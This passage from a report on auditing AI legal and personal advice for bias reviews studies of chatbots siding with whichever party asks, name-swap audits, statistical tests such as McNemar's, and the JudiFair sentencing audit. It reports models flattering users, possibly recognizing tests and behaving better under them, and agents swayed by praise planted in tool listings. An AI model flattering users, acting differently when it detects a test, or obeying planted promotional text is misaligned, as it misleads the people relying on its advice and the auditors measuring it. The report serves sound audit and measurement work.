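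Christian and Mazor included both parties' paragraphs in full in every prompt. One was labeled "My side of the story" and the other "Their side of the story", and the model had to answer in one word whether it sided with "You" or "Them". They ran each of the 60 disputes with each party as the user and with each paragraph first, for a total of 60 × 2 × 2 = 240 prompts. Since the two accounts of a dispute stayed the same, only the labels or the order could change the model's answer. They then averaged the results over the two orders.

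The model's support for each party was measured in log-odds, whose units are called logits. The tilt toward the user is the model's support for a party when that party is the user, minus its support for the same party when the other party is the user. This tilt averaged 16.10 logits for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and 9.34 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

In a dispute the model would otherwise consider evenly balanced, a tilt of 9.34 favors whichever party is the user by 4.67 logits, or odds of about 107 to 1. For Qwen, the odds would be about 3,100 to 1. Qwen tilted toward the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 tilted against the user in a minority of them, which its average doesn't show.

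Telling the models to be fair helped only a little. Under three different instructions, Qwen's tilt stayed above 11 logits, while GPT-4.1's fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 under most of them. But when told not to be sycophantic or biased toward the person asking, GPT-4.1 tilted 5.94 logits against the user.

The researchers also tried hiding which party was asking. They gave the same dispute to a fresh copy of the model with random labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", then showed the copy's verdict to the original model and asked it to decide. (The models could have consulted a copy on their own, but they rarely did, and often left out necessary information when they did.) GPT-4.1 followed the blind verdict in 79 percent of cases, and the tilt became much smaller with both models. Some tilt remained because both models followed the verdict more often when it favored the user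 (83 percent versus 76 percent for GPT-4.1).

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic". The evidence for the tilt is strong, but it doesn't require this interpretation. If the labels "my side" and "their side" are still in the prompt, the model may weigh the blind verdict with the same tilt that affected its original answer, which would not show intent.

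The blind copy is useful for auditing legal advice because it can't side with the user, but it is still told which person is the landlord, so blinding won't remove any lean toward landlords. The experiment wasn't designed to find such a lean, and its disputes have no pair of roles in common. It also has no answer key, so it measures which side a model takes, not whether the model is wrong. GPT-4.1 is well behind the current frontier, and requiring a one-word verdict excludes the qualifications that a normal answer might contain.

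### One conflict, two tellings

In practice, users give a chatbot only their own side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where the forum had decided that the poster was wrong. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51 percent of cases. That is a high error rate if the forum was right, but a model that was reluctant to blame anybody would produce the same figure, because the sample has no cases where the poster was in the right.

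Cheng and colleagues also tested how affirming answers affect people, in two experiments with 1,604 participants. People who received these answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, and they rated the answers as better. A landlord whom a chatbot wrongly supports may likewise see little reason to check its advice.

*ELEPHANT*, a set of tests for sycophancy in personal advice, includes 1,591 pairs of posts. Each pair contains a post whose writer the forum judged blameless and a retelling from the other party's perspective. The model gives a one-word verdict on each version and counts as sycophantic if it clears both tellers (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Blame The Preferences*). *ELEPHANT* tested 11 models and found that they affirm whichever side the user takes.

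Giving the model only one party's account is closer to real use than giving it both, but the comparison is less controlled. Each party chooses what to stress and what to leave out, so a model that simply treated each account as accurate might clear both parties of blame without favoring users as such. A legal audit could use prompts with agreed facts to test whether the asker's identity changes the answer. It could also use prompts with each party's own account to measure how much further apart the answers move when users tell the story their way.

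Another way to separate these effects is to change who makes a claim. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) adds a statement endorsing a wrong answer to a factual question and attributes it either to the user or to someone else. If the model accepts the wrong answer equally often in both cases, it isn't deferring to the user in particular. In the overtime example, either the user or a coworker might falsely claim that salaried staff never get overtime.

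Opposed prompts also help distinguish sycophancy from a stable opinion. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, gave the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct two contradictory user opinions on each of 25 topics. The model agreed 90 percent of the time when the user preferred books to movies and disagreed at a similar rate when the user preferred movies, so it had a stable preference for books. Testing only the first opinion would have made this look like sycophancy. On seven topics, such as cats versus dogs, the model agreed with both opinions, at an average rate of 93.2 percent. It almost never agreed with plainly false statements, such as that the Earth is flat. If legal advice follows the same pattern, models will side with the user least on well-known rules and most where the law is unsettled or the model is uncertain about it.

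A model can side with the user by being vague as well as by agreeing. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgments of people's actions and opinions with the answers they gave those same people directly. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were more agreeable or more noncommittal in their direct answers. For example, a chatbot might say that a landlord owes a tenant their deposit back, but give a vague answer when the landlord asks.

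A neutral version of each question, with no party asking, can serve as a baseline for measuring how much a model sides with the user. It can also help show whether one party gets unusually good answers or the other gets unusually bad ones. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) does something similar by presenting a factual question as a bet, either between the user and a friend or between two of the user's friends. But the result depends on how the neutral version is worded. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, found that the same models looked mostly resistant to leading questions with one neutral wording and balanced with another. Comparing the worker's prompt directly with the employer's avoids this problem.

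### From name swaps to workplace claims

Many researchers tested whether a name changed a model's answer before they tested whether models side with the user in disputes. These audits copied hiring studies in which applications differ only in the name. The audits don't need an answer key, because a person's name should not affect the answer.

In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked GPT-4 for advice such as how much to offer a named seller for a used bicycle, or what salary to offer a named lawyer. They combined 42 prompt templates with 40 names and ran each combination 100 times, for 168,000 answers. Names common among Black women got the worst results. Giving the model a relevant number, such as the bicycle's estimated value, removed the gap in most scenarios, while extra description sometimes widened it. Errors that favor one party may also be more common when a prompt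 leaves out such figures, as many real questions do.

The direction of the bias depends on the task. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and made eight versions of each, changing the names, pronouns and other signs of race and gender. They also confirmed that the models could usually identify the intended race and gender. Most of the models rated women and minority applicants moderately higher than otherwise identical men and white applicants. Salinas and colleagues found the opposite in their advice scenarios, so an auditor who finds a bias in advice about wages can't assume the same bias in advice about leases.

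Geiger and colleagues' salary study included an early test of swapping the asker. They told four versions of ChatGPT that Google was about to hire a new graduate and asked for an opening salary offer, sometimes as the graduate and sometimes as the hiring manager. They also varied the graduate's gender, university and major, and sent each of the 7,600 prompts to each version 13 times. Changing the asker affected the offer far more than changing the gender did. The median offer was $7,500 to $25,000 higher when the graduate asked, depending on the version.

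This gap is not evidence of an error, because employees open high and employers open low in most negotiations, and an adviser to either should take that into account. Without an agreed figure for what the job is worth, the study also can't show whether ChatGPT's advice was better overall for one side. The overtime prompts avoid this problem because the law fixes the amount.

Newer audits are much larger. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) collected 1.9 billion data points from 16 models by swapping the names of politicians, countries and companies. The correct answer for each test sentence was the same whatever name appeared in it, so any change in a model's answer caused by the name was an error. The models favored Western companies and penalized defense and pharmaceutical firms. An audit of legal advice should therefore name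 real employers in its prompts only if it compares several.

In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) found 506 everyday situations in which agents running on GPT-5.4 made different choices depending on the race, gender or politics they had been assigned. The researchers searched for such cases, rewriting a scenario up to three times if it showed no difference. As they state, the collection therefore can't show how common the differences are. The reporters' list of MyCity errors has the same limitation.

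*BiasLab* comes closest to the conflict between workers and employers. It asked models how far they agreed with claims such as "Remote Work is more productive than Office Work", and with the same claims after the two sides were swapped. With six topics, ten models, 12 languages and 30 repeats of each version, it gathered 43,200 answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, all ten models leaned toward remote work, by 0.34 to 0.94 points, and toward a four-day week, by 0.11 to 0.91.

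The exchanged version is necessary because a model may agree with both claims. Llama 4 Maverick agreed that a five-day week benefits organizations more than a four-day one, with an average score of 0.51, but it also agreed with the reverse, with an average of 1.10. The first claim alone would have suggested that the model favored five days, when its answers mostly reflected a tendency to agree.

The reverse pattern appeared on the question of whether men or women make better managers. GPT-5.2 rejected the claim that men do as strongly as the scale allows, and rejected the same claim about women about half as strongly. *BiasLab* describes the second result as partial endorsement of women, but its overall score of −0.51 for the model is possible only if the model disagreed with both claims. An even-handed model would have rejected both equally, so GPT-5.2 still leans toward women, but much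 less than if it had agreed that women make better managers.

These preferences don't consistently favor workers or employers. Many workers would welcome remote work and a four-day week, but all ten models also favored AI-assisted hiring, which employers have more reason to want. The claims also aren't tied to a person asking for advice, so *BiasLab* can't measure whether models side with the user.

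### Errors by party in legal advice

No published audit appears to have used an answer key and questions from both parties to measure which party AI errors favor in employment, tenancy, tax, consumer or insurance advice. Christian and Mazor swapped the asker but had no answer key, while studies of legal accuracy have answer keys but usually don't record whom the errors favor.

*DRAssist* (2025) comes nearest. It had three language models read real disputes and pick the party with the stronger case. In disputes over internet domain names, one of the models, Mistral, picked the complainant in all but two cases. So it made at most two errors against complainants, but got nearly every case wrong that the respondent should have won. Even in the best setting, with Llama, the models identified only 31 percent of the cases in which the respondent was stronger. They did better overall on a separate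 set of insurance disputes. The domain name results are clear evidence of errors in one direction, but the cause may be a preference for whoever brings the complaint, or for whoever usually wins such cases. A fact flip would help identify the cause, because it would create a matching dispute in which the respondent should win.

*LegalHalluLens* (2026) sorts errors in reading contracts by direction, such as whether the model left out or added a condition, but not by which party they favor. The model qwen3-32b left out a condition in 23.7 percent of its errors, and gpt-5.2 added one that wasn't in the contract in 21.0 percent of its errors. Which party such an error favors depends on the clause. If a summary drops "within 50 miles" from a clause that bars a worker from joining a competitor, the worker may turn down a job 100 miles away that the contract allows. If it drops a condition on the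 worker's bonus, the error favors the worker. An auditor could reuse the method by noting in advance which party each condition protects.

### Artificial prompts and recognized tests

The overtime prompts include every relevant fact and nothing else, which makes them tidier than what a real worker is likely to type. Artificial prompts make pairs easy to control, but a gap measured with them may differ from the gap users experience.

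Elbouanani and colleagues checked their name-swap results by measuring the same biases on real news articles, social media posts and other texts. The results agreed closely, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.98 for the base version of Llama 3 70B, depending on the dataset and language. This supports using artificial prompts to rank which names a model favors. But the tasks involved labeling short texts, and a long conversation about an eviction gives a model many more ways to go wrong.

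Neutral prompts may also understate how much models side with the user. *SyPS* (2026) measured how models react to social cues in a prompt and notes that people seldom describe their situation neutrally. They may be upset, certain that they are right, or looking for reassurance. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, models agreed more when the user sounded unsure. An auditor could write each pair in several moods, as long as the worker and the employer show the same mood in each version. If the worker sounded frightened and the employer calm, the auditor couldn't tell whether role or mood had changed the advice.

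Models can sometimes recognize a test, because hundreds of prompts with the same layout, clean facts and a request for a one-word answer don't look like ordinary use. If recognizing the test makes a model more careful with both prompts in a pair, it will make fewer errors for both parties, and the gap between their error rates will probably shrink. The audit would then make the model look fairer than it is with real users. Matching the prompts doesn't prevent this, because both look equally artificial.

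Published tests can also become unreliable. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* warns that if developers train models against requests with a particular wording, a test that keeps that wording will no longer detect the problem, even though the models still give way to a hesitant user. An auditor should keep some pairs private and write new ones for each model release.

To check whether the model recognizes that it is being tested, the auditor can rewrite a sample of pairs using questions that real people sent to a hotline or posted online, keeping their misspellings and irrelevant details, and compare the resulting gap with the gap from the tidy versions. The auditor can also check whether the prompts give away their purpose. Alexander and colleagues had two researchers read each scenario without knowing whether it tested race, gender or politics. They sent 40 scenarios for closer review and dropped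 26 because the wording hinted at the answer. If a reader can guess from a single overtime prompt that it belongs to a study of bias, the prompt needs rewriting, since the model may be able to guess this too.

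## Statistical tests for directional bias

Even a chatbot that favors neither party will usually make a few more errors in one direction than the other, because its answers vary and an audit covers only some of the possible questions. A statistical test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one the auditor found. The test can't identify the cause of the gap, which might still be a habit of answering "no" or a difference in question difficulty.

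### McNemar's test

Suppose an auditor gives 100 fact-flip pairs to Chatbot B, the hypothetical model that wrongly answers 20 percent of worker-right questions and 5 percent of employer-right questions. The table sorts the pairs by which answers were wrong.

| | Employer-right version correct | Employer-right version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker-right version correct | 77 | 3 | 80 |
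| Worker-right version wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

In 18 pairs, the only error favored the employer, so the gross measure is 18 percent. Subtracting the 3 pairs in which the only error favored the worker gives a net measure of 15 percentage points.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the 21 pairs with exactly one error. The other 79 don't help either side. When the chatbot gets both versions wrong, one error favors the employer and the other favors the worker. If the chatbot has no lean, each of the 21 single errors is equally likely to favor either party, like the toss of a coin. The chance of 18 or more heads in 21 tosses is

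(1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330) ÷ 2²¹ = 1,562 ÷ 2,097,152 ≈ 0.00074

where the four numbers in the first bracket count the ways to get zero, one, two or three tails. The auditor would have been just as interested in a lean toward workers, so the test doubles this figure. The result, *p* ≈ 0.0015, means that a chatbot with no lean would produce a split this uneven in about one audit in 670.

This is the exact form of the test. An approximate form needs only a pocket calculator. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of single errors in each direction,

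*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*) = 15 / √21 ≈ 3.27

which corresponds to a *p* of about 0.0011 on the normal curve.

The exact form is more cautious than it needs to be. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each form would raise a false alarm in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The usual threshold of 0.05 allows false alarms in up to 5 percent of studies, but the exact form averaged 2.0 percent. It therefore misses more real gaps. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 25 points, it needed an average of 49 pairs across several settings, while a variant called mid-*p* needed 43.

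The mid-*p* variant subtracts the probability of the exact split that the auditor observed from the exact *p*-value. For Chatbot B, that gives 0.00149 − 0.00063 = 0.00086. The mid-*p* false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent in every scenario, whereas the approximate form exceeded 5 percent in 29 percent of them, though never by more than 0.4 percentage points. Fagerland and colleagues recommend mid-*p* for general use and advise against reporting the exact form. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of ways to evaluate medical AI, also notes that researchers often prefer mid-*p* for small and moderate samples.

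All three forms lead to the same conclusion about Chatbot B, but they can lead to different ones in closer cases. In a cancer study that Fagerland and colleagues reanalyzed, 16 patients gained a complete response after further treatment and 6 lost one. The exact form gives a *p* of 0.053 and the mid-*p* form gives 0.035, so a strict 0.05 threshold would lead to opposite conclusions.

A *p*-value doesn't measure the size of a lean. If the auditor had needed 10,000 pairs to find the same 18 and 3 errors, McNemar's test would still give 0.0015, but the gap would be only 0.15 points. The auditor should therefore report the gap with a margin of error. For *n* pairs, the standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one audit to another, is

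√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √18.75 / 100 ≈ 4.3 points

The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 6.5 to 23.5 points. Chatbot B almost certainly errs more often in the employer's favor on questions like these, but 100 pairs are too few to estimate precisely how much more often.

### Four-fifths, and two or three standard deviations

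An auditor may want to borrow US discrimination law's methods for comparing two rates, because courts and regulators know them. The better known is the four-fifths rule, which appears in guidelines on hiring tests that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies issued in 1978. If an employer hires 50 percent of white applicants and 35 percent of Black applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.70. Because this is below 0.80, the agencies would generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for a substantially lower rate of selection that disadvantages a group.

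The EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) describes the four-fifths rule as a "rule of thumb" for directing agency staff to serious discrepancies, not a legal definition of discrimination. Under the EEOC (2024) text of the rule, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it comes from small numbers and isn't statistically significant.

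The EEOC may soon rescind its guidelines on disparate impact. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines are unconstitutional, and the EEOC later sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. Auditors can still calculate the ratio even if the guidelines are rescinded.

The other guideline comes from *Castaneda v. Partida*, a 1977 Supreme Court case about grand juries. The Court remarked that in large samples, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" between the expected and observed numbers would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. A Texas county had summoned 870 people as grand jurors over 11 years. Mexican Americans made up 79.1 percent of the population, so a random draw would have included about 688 of them, but only 339 were summoned.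 The standard deviation was about 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. The Court cited the same guideline that year in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, a case about hiring teachers.

Two standard deviations correspond to a *p* of about 0.05, and three to about 0.003. To apply the guideline to two error rates, an auditor divides the gap between them by its standard error. If the 200 answers in the example came from two independent samples, with 100 questions of each kind and an overall error rate of 12.5 percent, the standard error would be

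√(0.125 × 0.875 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 4.7 points

so the gap of 15 points would be about 3.2 standard errors. The table collects the results for Chatbot B.

| Comparison | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, 80% and 95% | Ratio of 0.84 | Passes the four-fifths rule |
| Errors, 20% and 5% | Ratio of 4 | Four times as many errors against workers |
| Gap, as independent samples | 3.2 standard errors | Exceeds two or three standard deviations |
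| McNemar's exact test | *p* ≈ 0.0015 | Very unlikely to be chance |

An auditor could therefore use the same 200 answers to claim that Chatbot B passes a federal test of fairness or that it makes four times as many errors against workers as against employers. Both claims are arithmetically correct, but the first compares rates of correct answers and the second compares error rates. The four-fifths rule is very lenient when applied to correct answers from an accurate chatbot. A chatbot that correctly answered every question where the employer was right could get one in five wrong where the worker was right and still pass, although all its errors would favor employers.

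When errors are rare, the ratio of two error rates can make a small difference look large. If a chatbot wrongly answers 2 of 100 questions where the worker is right and 1 of 100 where the employer is right, it makes twice as many errors against workers, but a single different answer would have made the counts equal. An auditor should publish both error rates and the gap between them, so that readers can calculate whichever ratio they want.

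The choice of cutoff can also change the result. In their study of applications for teaching jobs, Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate each real applicant from 1 to 5 and compared the groups' selection rates at three cutoffs. When only a 5 counted as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants. When a 4 also counted, white applicants did better, and when a 3 did too, there was little difference. The estimates were imprecise, so chance may explain part of the reversal. People running a legal audit make the same choice when they decide how many points of the answer key an answer can miss and still count as correct.

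Unlike the four-fifths rule, the standard-deviation guideline depends heavily on the size of the audit. With 10,000 questions of each kind, error rates of 10 and 11 percent differ by 2.3 standard errors, which exceeds two standard deviations even though the gap is one percentage point. With 20 questions of each kind, Chatbot B's rates of 20 and 5 percent would differ by only 1.4 standard errors.

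Treating the two halves of each pair as independent makes little difference here, because the chatbot got both versions wrong in only two pairs. But if all five of its errors on employer-right questions had been in pairs where it also got the worker-right version wrong, the 15 pairs with a single error would all favor the employer, and McNemar's exact test would give a *p* of about 0.00006. The calculation for independent samples would still give a difference of 3.2 standard errors, because it ignores the pairing.

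### Repeated answers to the same question

An auditor who asks Chatbot B 100 worker-right questions ten times each will have 1,000 answers, but they are not independent, because all ten answers to a question share whatever makes it easy or hard for the chatbot. The correlation *ρ* between two answers to the same question, scored as right or wrong, measures this dependence. It is 0 if every question has the same chance of a wrong answer, and 1 if the chatbot always gets some questions wrong and always gets the rest right.

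With *n* questions and *m* answers to each, the data carry about as much information as this many independent answers:

effective sample size = *nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If *ρ* is 0.8, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 1,000 / 8.2, or about 122. A correlation this high is plausible for a consistent model. With an overall error rate of 20 percent, the next answer to the same question has an 84 percent chance of being wrong after a wrong answer, compared with 4 percent after a right one.

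An auditor who overlooked this would calculate a standard error of about 1.3 points for the error rate, when the correct figure is about 3.6. An ordinary gap of one standard error between the two kinds of question could then appear to be almost three. Asking each question 1,000 times wouldn't help much, because with a *ρ* of 0.8, the effective sample size for 100 questions can never exceed 125. Writing another 100 questions would double the effective sample size.

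Repeating the questions does help if the auditor wants to know only how the chatbot treats these particular 100, since more repeats give a more exact answer. Most auditors want to make a broader claim about questions of this kind, and the formula is for that claim.

The usual remedy is to resample by question, a method statisticians call the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 pairs at random from the 100 in the audit. The same pair can come up more than once, and others will not come up at all.
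2. Each time a pair comes up, include every answer to both of its versions.
3. Calculate the gap between the two error rates.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and discard the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of the gaps.

The remaining gaps form a 95 percent confidence interval. For the original 100 pairs, with one answer to each version, it would run from about 7 to 24 points, close to the formula's result. Unlike the formula, resampling still works when there are ten answers per version, because it always keeps the answers to a question together.

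Questions can also resemble each other. If an auditor writes ten pairs about the same overtime rule, a chatbot that misunderstands the rule may get all ten wrong, so the auditor should resample by rule instead of by pair. Gaebler and colleagues likewise treated the eight versions of each real application as a single unit when they calculated their margins of error.

Large answer counts in published audits call for similar care. *BiasLab* collected 43,200 answers about only six topics, which is enough to measure a model's opinion on remote work but not to estimate its leanings across workplace questions in general.

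### How many questions an audit needs

The number of questions an audit needs depends mostly on the smallest gap the auditor wants to be able to detect. For a significance threshold of 0.05 and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap between error rates *p* and *q*, the approximate number of questions of each kind is

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

The 7.85 comes from the threshold and the 80 percent, which statisticians call the power of the test.

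| Error rates to tell apart | Questions needed of each kind |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | About 70 |
| 10% and 15% | About 680 |
| 10% and 12% | About 3,800 |

Repeats of a question don't count toward these numbers. Lawyers have to write or check an answer key for each separate question, so small gaps are expensive to detect. An audit with 200 questions of each kind has only about a one in three chance of detecting a gap between error rates of 10 and 15 percent.

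Pairing can reduce the sample size needed. If the chatbot gets both versions wrong in 5 percent of pairs, about 470 pairs are enough to distinguish a 10 percent error rate from a 15 percent one. If its errors on the two versions are unrelated, pairing hardly reduces the sample size, and the auditor needs about 690 pairs. The auditor won't know in advance how often the errors coincide, so it makes sense to run a small pilot first.

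### Many comparisons and choices made in advance

Auditors rarely rely on a single comparison, and they have reason to look beyond the overall result, since opposite leans in different areas of law can cancel out. Employee representatives raised a similar concern about the EEOC's "bottom line" policy, under which agencies usually don't examine the separate steps of a hiring process if the overall result shows no adverse impact. The agencies adopted the policy to save enforcement resources, but the representatives objected that hiring some members of a minority doesn't justify discrimination against others.

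Each additional comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests five areas of law in four models and three languages makes 60 comparisons. If none of the models is biased, about three comparisons will still be significant at the 0.05 level, and the chance of at least one is about 95 percent if the comparisons are independent. Someone who published only the most striking result could make almost any set of models look biased.

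The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With 60 comparisons, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0008. Chatbot B's *p* of 0.0015 would no longer be significant, though it would be with 20 comparisons. Because this correction makes real leans harder to find, it is often better to name one main comparison before the test and treat the rest as leads for a later audit with new questions.

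Choices made after seeing the results have much the same effect as extra comparisons. The auditor may have to decide whether refusals count as errors, how many omitted points make an answer wrong, what weights to use and which questions to drop as ambiguous. Each choice may be reasonable, but an auditor who tries several combinations and reports the one with the clearest gap has in effect run several tests. Deciding when to stop raises the same problem. If an auditor checks the results after every 100 questions, up to ten times, and stops as soon as *p* falls below 0.05, an unbiased chatbot will fail about 19 percent of the time.

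To prevent this, before running the audit, the auditor can publish a plan that states the questions, coding rules, main comparison, test and sample size, or deposit it with a third party. An unexpected pattern may still be worth reporting if the auditor makes clear that it wasn't part of the plan.

### When a test finds no significant gap

People often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of balance. Suppose an auditor with little money tests the same Chatbot B on only 20 pairs, and four single errors favor the employer while one favors the worker. The gap is 15 points, as before, but McNemar's exact test gives a *p* of 0.375, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 6 points in the worker's favor to 36 in the employer's. A developer could accurately report that this audit found no statistically significant bias.

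To support a claim of balance, the auditor needs an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the gap is too large unless the data show otherwise. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable gap. With a margin of 5 points, the test must reject both a gap of 5 points or more in the employer's favor and one of 5 points or more in the worker's. At the 0.05 level, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −5 and +5 points.

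The table applies the test to three hypothetical audits of other chatbots. A positive gap favors the employer.

| Pairs | Single errors favoring employer / worker | Gap | 90% confidence interval | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 / 10 | 1.0 point | −6.5 to 8.5 | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 60 / 52 | 0.8 points | −0.9 to 2.5 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 600 / 520 | 0.8 points | 0.2 to 1.4 | Yes |

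The errors in the first audit are split about as evenly as possible, but 100 pairs are too few to rule out a gap of 5 points. If about a fifth of pairs contain a single error, an auditor needs around 720 pairs for an 80 percent chance of showing that a perfectly balanced chatbot is within 5 points. The third chatbot has a statistically significant lean toward employers (*p* ≈ 0.02) but also passes the equivalence test, because the lean is real but smaller than the margin.

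The result therefore depends heavily on the margin, and statistics can't determine what the margin should be. If a million workers ask a chatbot about their pay and the law is on their side, each additional percentage point of error means another 10,000 wrong answers in their employers' favor. A margin of 5 points would allow 50,000. Auditors should choose the margin before the test and explain it in terms of the wrong answers it would allow, since anyone who can widen it afterward can make almost any chatbot pass.

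### JudiFair

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) combined several of these methods in a large audit of models acting as criminal judges. They started with 1,100 documents from Chinese criminal cases and 65 characteristics that should not affect a sentence, such as the defendant's gender, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. Each characteristic had two or more values, for a total of 161. They wrote every value into every document, producing a set of 177,100 case facts (1,100 × 161) called JudiFair. They left out cases where a characteristic was legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They then asked 16 models for a sentence.

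Hu and colleagues measured three things separately:

- Inconsistency is the share of documents for which the sentence changes when a characteristic changes.
- Bias is a tendency for a characteristic to make sentences longer or shorter.
- Imbalanced inaccuracy means that a model's sentences are further from the real ones for some groups than for others, in either direction.

Like a gross measure, inconsistency includes random changes. At temperature zero, it ranged from 7.5 percent for GLM 4 Flash to 58.8 percent for LFM 40B. The study didn't subtract the changes that identical repeats would have produced, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the inconsistency came from the characteristics.

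To measure bias, the researchers used a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic on the length of the sentence:

ln(months + 1) = *γ* + Σ *α*ⱼ Treatedⱼ + Σ *β*ᵢ IDᵢ + *ε*

*γ* is a constant, and *ε* is the remaining variation. Treatedⱼ is 1 if the document has a particular value, such as a female defendant, and 0 otherwise. The ID terms give each document its own baseline, so the regression compares versions of the same case rather than a theft with a murder. Because the outcome is a logarithm, *α*ⱼ is roughly a percentage change. For GLM 4, *α* was 0.069 for moving a case from a primary court to a high court, which means the sentence was about 7 percent longer. The researchers clustered the standard errors by document for the same reason that an auditor would resample by question.

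An auditor could use the same regression on fact-flip pairs. The outcome would be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and each pair would have its own baseline. For Chatbot B, the *α* for worker-right questions would be 0.15, the same as the net measure.

The 65 characteristics had 161 values in total. One value of each characteristic served as the reference, which left 96 tests per model. At a threshold of 0.1, chance alone would make about ten of them significant. Hu and colleagues therefore counted each model's significant results and calculated how likely chance was to produce at least that many. At temperature zero, 14 of 15 models had more than chance could plausibly explain. Phi 4 had the most, with significant effects for 39 of the 65 characteristics. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but some aren't. For example, three religions were compared with the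 same atheist versions, so a fluke in those versions could make all three comparisons significant. This overlap probably doesn't change the overall conclusion, because most of the models exceeded the expected number by a wide margin.

LFM 40B was the only model that passed, but it was also the most inconsistent. Hu and colleagues point out that random variation makes a bias harder to detect, so passing doesn't make LFM 40B the fairest model. When they raised the temperature to 1, Phi 4's count fell from 39 to fewer than 15. An auditor who tested only at that temperature would have reported that Phi 4 was much less biased.

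The direction of some biases varied. Hu and colleagues write that models influenced by the defendant's gender generally treated women more leniently, as earlier studies of human judges had found, but their detailed results are more mixed. Qwen2.5 72B gave women sentences about 4 percent shorter, while Gemini 1.5 Flash gave them sentences about 11 percent longer. Most of the models were small or mid-sized and are now well behind the best, so the study's methods are more useful to an auditor than its figures.

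The study found significant imbalanced inaccuracy in 14 of 15 models at temperature zero, but this measure ignores whether predictions are too high or too low. In the study's example, the real sentence is 150 months for both men and women, and a model predicts 100 months for men and 200 for women. Both predictions are off by 50 months, so the measure shows no imbalance, even though the predictions differ by more than eight years. In a legal audit, if a model understated workers' claims and employers' defenses by the same amount, whether the audit showed a gap would depend on which errors the auditor converted to absolute values. The auditor should therefore keep the sign of each error.

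The sentences in the court records are also a weaker standard than an answer key, because the judges who gave them may have been biased. Hu and colleagues found that models whose sentences were closer to the real ones tended to show more bias, possibly because they had learned the judges' patterns. The altered documents also have no real sentences of their own. If a case originally had a male defendant, the version with a female defendant can only be compared with the sentence the judge gave the man.

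## What makes AI advice favor one party

A significant gap shows that a chatbot errs more often in one party's favor, but the gap could have several causes that need different remedies. If a chatbot favors landlords because its operator told it to, the operator can delete the instruction, but if the cause is that it doesn't know the city's tenancy rules, somebody has to supply them. An outside auditor can't inspect the training data, but can test each possible cause by predicting how changing one input would affect the gap, then making the change. The auditor should first rule out a habit of answering "no", harder questions on one side, and siding with the user, because each can be mistaken for the causes below.

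### One side writes more of the guidance

A language model may learn about a type of dispute mostly from text written by one side. Suppose law firms that defend employers wrote most of the web pages about overtime. Each page could be accurate but emphasize exemptions and defenses, because those interest the firms' clients. A model trained on these pages might describe the exemptions in detail and leave out the worker's deadline for filing a claim. On evictions, tenant groups might write more than landlords do, and the errors would then favor tenants. Without a count of who writes such pages, this explanation is only a hypothesis.

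AI advice may favor a party because of how that party describes itself. Experiments with AI agents that choose software tools from directories, where each provider writes its own listing, make this more plausible. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) added praise that makes no checkable claim, such as "world-class", to some listings. Several such phrases together made two small OpenAI models pick the praised tool more often, by about 43 percentage points. Checkable claims had no more effect than praise, and a warning in the system prompt changed the behavior of only one model in five.

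The publisher's name can matter as well as the wording. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) concludes that models have hidden preferences among sources, which influence what they write. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) cites evidence that agents favor certain providers even among tools that work equally well. In all of this work, though, the models chose among products or sources they were given, so the results don't show what a model learns about tenancy law in training.

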